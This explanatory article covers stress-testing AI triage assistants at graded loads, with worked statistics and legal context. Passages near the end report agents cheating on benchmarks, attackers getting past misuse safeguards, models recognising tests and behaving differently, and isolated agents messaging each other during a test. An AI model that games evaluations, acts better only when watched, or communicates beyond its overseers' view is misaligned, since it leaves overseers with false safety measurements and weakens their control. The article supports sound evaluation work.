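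The closest published example is a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, although it recognised classic emergencies such as strokes. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) adds that playing down the symptoms shifted the advice strongly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. Race, gender and access to care had no significant effect. Four factors that are each present or absent make 16 versions, so this kind of design can show which factors matter but not how their effects grow as each factor gets stronger.

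In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam. The product had to choose one of four letters, could not ask questions and had to set aside its own knowledge. A hospital can check whether this objection applies to its own assistant by running the same cases in the exam format and in the format patients will use. It should decide whether to deploy the assistant based on the results from the format patients will use.

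### Choosing and grading the loads

The hospital can find the relevant loads in past triage conversations, incident reports and interviews with nurses. It should also record which loads tend to occur together. Its list might be:

- old notes that have nothing to do with today's problem
- false or outdated statements in the record
- patients who play down their symptoms
- extra tasks, such as filling in an insurance form
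- pressure from staff to keep beds free

Each load needs a measurable scale, such as the number of old notes or of symptoms the patient plays down. The levels tested should include an ordinary amount, an amount that only one real conversation in 20 exceeds, and an amount greater than any seen so far. Clinicians who don't know which level they are reading should check that the right recommendation is the same at every level. Otherwise the test may count a sensible change of advice as a failure.

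### Locating the breakdown point

Testers start with widely spaced levels of pressure, then add levels where results change fastest. In an invented example, a hospital requires that its AI assistant under-triage at most 3% of emergencies. The hospital tests the assistant on 400 emergency cases with 0, 20, 40, 80 and 160 old notes. Errors jump between 40 and 80 notes, so it also tests 50, 60 and 70 notes.

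| Old notes | Emergencies under-triaged, out of 400 | Rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 40 | 6 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 7 | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 19 | 4.8% | 6.9% |
| 70 | 33 | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 | 41 | 10.3% | 13.1% |
| 160 | 70 | 17.5% | 21.0% |

The upper limit is the highest true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result (the top of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A straight line between the results for 50 and 60 notes crosses 3% at about 54 notes, which is the estimated breakdown point. To measure the uncertainty in this estimate, testers can draw 400 cases at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, recalculate the crossing point, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the crossing points gives a range for the estimate. Each drawn case should keep its results from every level, because the same patients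 appear at each one.

The permitted load should be lower than the estimate. A cautious rule is to work up from the lightest level and stop before the first one whose upper limit exceeds 3%. Here that rule permits 40 notes, even though the observed rate at 50 was only 1.8%. Because the testers chose the extra levels after seeing the first results, they should confirm the 40-note limit on new cases. The hospital's software can then send any patient with more than 40 old notes straight to a nurse.

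### Severe errors and reversals

This breakdown would barely change average accuracy. If one patient in 20 has an emergency, the rise in under-triage from 1.5% to 10.3% lowers accuracy across all patients by less than half a percentage point. The hospital therefore needs to count severe errors separately, preferably for each type of emergency, as the supplement to the ChatGPT Health study does.

Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, propose reporting the lowest score as well as the average. They tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios, many with misleading or missing details. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and never scored below 0.53. GPT-5 also did the initial scoring, although people reviewed all the high-risk cases.

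The minimum score is hard to compare between tests because it tends to fall as testers add scenarios, and one scoring mistake can determine it. The rate of severe errors doesn't have these problems. Even when testers find no severe errors in *n* independent cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or about 0.4% for 690 cases.

Reversals of individual answers matter too, but some happen by chance. An assistant that gets a case right 90% of the time will give one right and one wrong answer in 18% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if nothing has changed. Testers should run every case several times at each pressure level so they can compare how often answers reverse between two levels with how often they reverse between two runs at the same level.

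In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied answer reversals caused by ordinary differences in how people write. They took about 1,900 diagnostic questions from two medical exams and changed the content, format or tone. Some of GPT-4.1 mini's answers changed from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right. Adding an urgent, anxious sentence had a smaller effect than changing the content or format.

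A program then rewrote real patients' messages as neutral medical descriptions. With these descriptions, the models' lists of possible diagnoses became shorter and more plausible, but they covered fewer of the most likely conditions and fewer of the dangerous ones. A hospital that scored only plausibility would choose the rewritten messages and miss more emergencies. The reference diagnoses came from several language models, not from the patients' eventual diagnoses, so the exact size of this trade-off is uncertain.

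### A small extra job as an early warning

A secondary task may show that the assistant is losing capacity before its triage decisions get worse. The hospital could ask the assistant to end every reply with the patient's drug allergies, which a program can check against the record. If the assistant misses an allergy in 1% of replies with 20 old notes and 15% with 40, while the rate of under-triage doesn't change, it may be close to its limit.

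As with any secondary task, the hospital must also run the cases without the allergy task. It then needs to check on new cases that missed allergies give early warning of under-triage. Missed allergies at one level should predict under-triage at the next level better than under-triage at the first level does. Without that evidence, a missed allergy may mean only that allergies are hard to find in long records. Good performance on the allergy task should never raise the permitted load, because the assistant may be attending to the allergies at the expense of the triage decision.

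### Testing combinations at an affordable cost

Testing five loads at three levels each gives 243 combinations (3^5). With 200 cases per combination and five runs of each case, the hospital would need 243,000 consultations, which would cost $24,300 at an assumed 10 cents each. Checking the answers could cost more, since a clinician would need about 400 hours to review a random 5% of them at two minutes each.

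A *fractional design* tests a chosen part of the full set of combinations. With only two levels per load, absent and high, there are 32 combinations. Testers can run the 16 that contain no loads, two loads or four loads. Each load is present in eight of these and absent from the other eight, so comparing the two groups gives its average effect. Testers can also measure all ten interactions between pairs, but they cannot separate the interaction of two loads from the joint interaction of the other three.

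Smaller fractions are worse because they can make the effect of one load indistinguishable from the interaction of two others. In one design with eight combinations, for example, the fourth load is present exactly when the first two are both present or both absent. A tester using this design could blame extra tasks (the fourth load) for harm that long records and false statements (the first two) cause together.

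*Pairwise coverage*, a method from software testing, tests every level of each load with every level of every other load at least once. Five loads at three levels each need only 11 combinations. These tests can expose a severe failure that a particular pair of load levels always causes, but they can't measure how the two loads interact. They also miss most three-way combinations. There are 270 ways to choose three loads and a level for each, and 11 tests can cover at most 110 of them.

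| Design | Combinations | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations, three levels | 243 | Sudden changes between the tested levels |
| One-third fraction, three levels | 81 | Confuses interactions of two loads with interactions of three |
| Half fraction, two levels | 16 | The same confusion, and the shape of every curve |
| Quarter fraction, two levels | 8 | Confuses single loads with interactions of two |
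| Pairwise coverage, three levels | 11 | Misses most sets of three and cannot measure interactions |

For triage, a reasonable plan is to run the half fraction first, then test the worst combinations on a full set of emergencies. The hospital should also test all the loads together at their permitted limits, since limits that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. If 40 old notes are safe only when patients describe their symptoms fully, the limit on notes has to be lower for patients who understate them. If the software can't recognise those patients, the lower limit has to apply to everyone.

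### How many cases an interaction needs

An interaction takes more cases to measure than a single effect because it combines the results of four conditions, or cells. Suppose accuracy is about 70% in every cell and each cell has *n* different cases. The variance of one answer is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the variance of the interaction is 4 × 0.21 ÷ *n*.

A common standard is a 5% test with 80% power. Such a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no interaction, and detects a real one of the chosen size 80% of the time. To meet it, the interaction has to be 2.8 times its standard error. An interaction of size *d* therefore requires

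*n* = 2.8² × 4 × 0.21 ÷ *d*² ≈ 6.6 ÷ *d*²

cases per cell. For an 18-point interaction, *d* is 0.18 and *n* is about 200. For a 6-point interaction, *n* is about 1,800, because an effect a third as large needs nine times as many cases. The number depends somewhat on the accuracies. If they are 85% with neither load, 75% with each alone and 59% with both, a 6-point interaction needs about 1,600 cases per cell.

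Testing the same cases under all four conditions reduces the number of cases needed. A case that is difficult under one condition tends to be difficult under the others, so much of its difficulty cancels out when testers compare its results. If the correlation between a case's results under any two conditions is *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting an 18-point interaction takes about 100 cases, and detecting a 6-point one takes about 900, each tested under all four conditions. A pilot study can estimate the correlation.

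The analysis also has to use the pairing. Testers can score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then calculate both − first alone − second alone + neither for each case. If the assistant triages a patient correctly except when both loads are present, the result for that patient is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The average of these results is the interaction, and testers can calculate its standard error from the spread of the results.

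To compare just two conditions, testers can use McNemar's test, as Jadhav and colleagues did for coding prompts. The test uses only cases whose results differ between the conditions. If *b* cases go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*). If *b* is 30 and *c* is 10, the statistic is 400 ÷ 40 = 10, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

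Adding new cases improves an estimate of average accuracy more than rerunning the same ones. If runs of the same case have a correlation of 0.7, running each of 40 cases five times estimates average accuracy about as precisely as running 53 separate cases once (200 runs ÷ a design effect of 3.8).

A fractional design uses cases efficiently because every combination contributes to every estimate. About 51 cases in each of the 16 combinations, or 816 answers in total, give each pairwise interaction the equivalent of 204 cases per cell. Correcting for testing ten interactions raises the number of cases needed by about 70%. But 51 cases are far too few to rule out severe errors in any one combination, since even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

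### Fitting a surface to several loads

A *response surface* is a formula that predicts performance from the amounts of several loads at once. It extends a dose-response curve to more than one load. For two loads, *x* and *y*, a simple version is

score = *a* + *bx* + *cy* + *dx*² + *ey*² + *fxy*

The squared terms let each curve bend, and *f* measures the interaction between the loads. Testers can spread cases across many combinations of loads instead of concentrating them in a few.

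de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, used this method on systems of AI agents that assess risks at banks. They wrote 50 clean prompts and made ten altered versions of each, with random amounts of four loads: contradictory claims, extra material, ambiguous references and out-of-date information. For each of five systems, they fitted formulas with 17 terms, including one for every pair of loads. Average quality fell by 32% to 35% from the clean prompts to the altered ones. The system that combined several independent analysts lost the most.

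Some of that loss may come from the scoring. The automatic judge deducted points when a system ignored contradictions, overload or out-of-date figures, and a clean prompt gives it little opportunity to make those mistakes. The formulas also explained only 45% to 49% of the variation in scores on average.

De la Chica and colleagues concluded that all five systems showed patterns that might help a future system learn from stress. They estimated the effective stress on each system from its scores, and these estimates varied more than the stress they had applied. Noise in the scores could also cause the extra variation, so this is weak evidence that there is anything to learn.

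The main limitation of a response surface for finding a breakdown point is that its formula is smooth. If performance stays flat and then drops, a quadratic curve will spread the drop over much of the range and may put the limit in the wrong place. The surface can help testers choose which combinations to examine next, but they should still set the permitted load from cases tested at and around that load.

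### An audit with eleven levels

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, came closer to testing a full series of graded levels. They invented 50 psychiatric patients, each with 15 clinical features, and asked four models to score each patient's risk of needing hospital admission. They then added up to 50 irrelevant features, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, in batches of five, which gave 11 levels. They tested each level with four styles of prompt and five runs per prompt, producing 44,000 scores in total.

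The main measure was how far a patient's average score moved, in either direction, from its starting value. For GPT-4o mini, this movement grew significantly under all four prompts as features accumulated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did not grow reliably under most of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell between the two, with clear growth under the neutral prompt. The paper reports its result under the "clinical judgment" prompt (*p* = 0.012) as significant, but that result does not meet the paper's own corrected threshold of about 0.004.

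The analysis fitted a straight line to the ten levels that had added features, so an effect that occurred early could go unnoticed. If the first five features changed Gemini's scores and the next 45 had no further effect, the line would be flat, just as it would be if irrelevant features had no effect at all. Plotting the average score at each level, including the one with no added features, would distinguish the two cases.

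The measure also can't be negative, so random variation alone makes it greater than zero. If a model's score for the same patient typically varies by 4 points between runs, two averages of five runs will differ by about 2 points even with no added features. Scores became more variable as features were added, which could explain some of the measure's growth. Running the baseline again would show how much change to expect by chance. The invented patients have no correct risk scores, so the audit measures stability rather than accuracy.

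### Developers' tests in late 2026

Few developers publish tests of this kind. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing "given a specific input". Load testing repeats that test over a graded series of inputs. Developers usually report safety tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The figures are often shares or averages over many situations, which can help compare models but do not show how behaviour changes with load.

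Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on models from many developers in early December 2026. Its cheating benchmark gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times and that the uncertainty is wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The repeats help measure chance variation, but the headline rate combines all the scenarios into one number.

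The tracker comes closer to varying load when it counts attempts by attackers. Its headline figures for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, the chance within 15 attempts would be 19% (1 − 0.986^15). A higher measured figure would suggest that persistence weakens the safeguards. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found them weaker under sustained pressure.

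Even a model that does well on all these tests needs a limit for each use, because a hospital's records and patients may place demands on it that the developer never tested.

| Test | What varies | Levels compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Circumstances of the patient | 16 versions, not graded by amount |
| Feier and colleagues | Misleading or missing details | Not graded by amount |
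| Li and colleagues | Content, format and tone | Changed or unchanged |
| de la Chica and colleagues | Four loads at once | Continuous, random amounts |
| Panda and colleagues | Irrelevant features | 11 |
| Gray Swan, cheating | Scenario | One combined rate |
| Gray Swan, misuse | Attempts by an attacker | One attempt in the headline figure |

### Legal duties

The EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and thresholds set in advance. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. These instructions would be a natural place to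 state a permitted load and the test results that support it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to listed uses such as triage from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Developers should check the current text of the Act for the dates in force.

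Triage software may also be a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021, requires software to perform reliably and repeatably in its intended use, and requires manufacturers to reduce the risks that follow from a single fault. That second rule is harder to apply to combined pressures, because each may be harmless alone and none has to be a fault. Neither law requires developers to test at increasing loads or use a factorial design, so a developer could test each load at one level and still argue that it had tested for robustness.

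### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a choice. It found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little information about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

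The size of the effect could decide whether a triage assistant passes. Suppose the assistant recognises 40% of the test cases as tests, and under-triages 1% of emergencies in those cases but 4% in the rest. Its measured error rate would be 2.8% (0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 4%), below the hospital's 3% limit. If it never mistook real patients for test cases, its error rate in use would be 4%.

A model could also distort the shape of the curve by recognizing that it is being tested. A record with 160 irrelevant notes and a threatening message looks artificial, so a model may be more likely to suspect a test at high loads. If it then becomes more careful, the test will hide part of the decline. Testers can reduce this problem by building cases from real records with the names removed, and by separately measuring signs that the model suspects a test at each load level.

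The hospital can also run the assistant in the background. It receives the same information as the triage nurses, but nobody sees its recommendations until the patient has been treated. Testers can then compare its error rate with the rate in the staged test at the same load. This method can't reproduce every condition of deployment, since the assistant isn't questioning patients and nobody is reacting to its advice.

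### Loads that nobody foresaw

Testers can only assess an assistant under the pressures they include in their tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that harmful behaviour specific to certain contexts may be harder to find than the company expects. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test. Testing each agent alone could not have shown what they would do together.

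The hospital can estimate how incomplete its list is with a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. Reviewers read a random sample of real conversations and sort the loads they find into types. The number of types that appear exactly once, divided by the number of conversations, estimates how many new types the next conversation will contain on average. If 10 types appear once each in 500 conversations, roughly one in 50 further conversations will contain a type not yet on the list, which is too often for an assistant that works without supervision.

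The software can catch some of these loads without anyone knowing what they are, by passing a patient to a nurse whenever the input falls outside the tested range, for example because the record is longer than any in the test or is in a language the testers did not use. A patient who lies about a symptom in a short, ordinary conversation would not trigger this rule, so nurses also need to check a random sample of the patients whom the assistant tells to wait. The hospital adds any new load they find to the list and tests it alone and with the others before raising a limit. It should also run the ladder again whenever the developer updates the model, because the old breakdown point may no longer apply.
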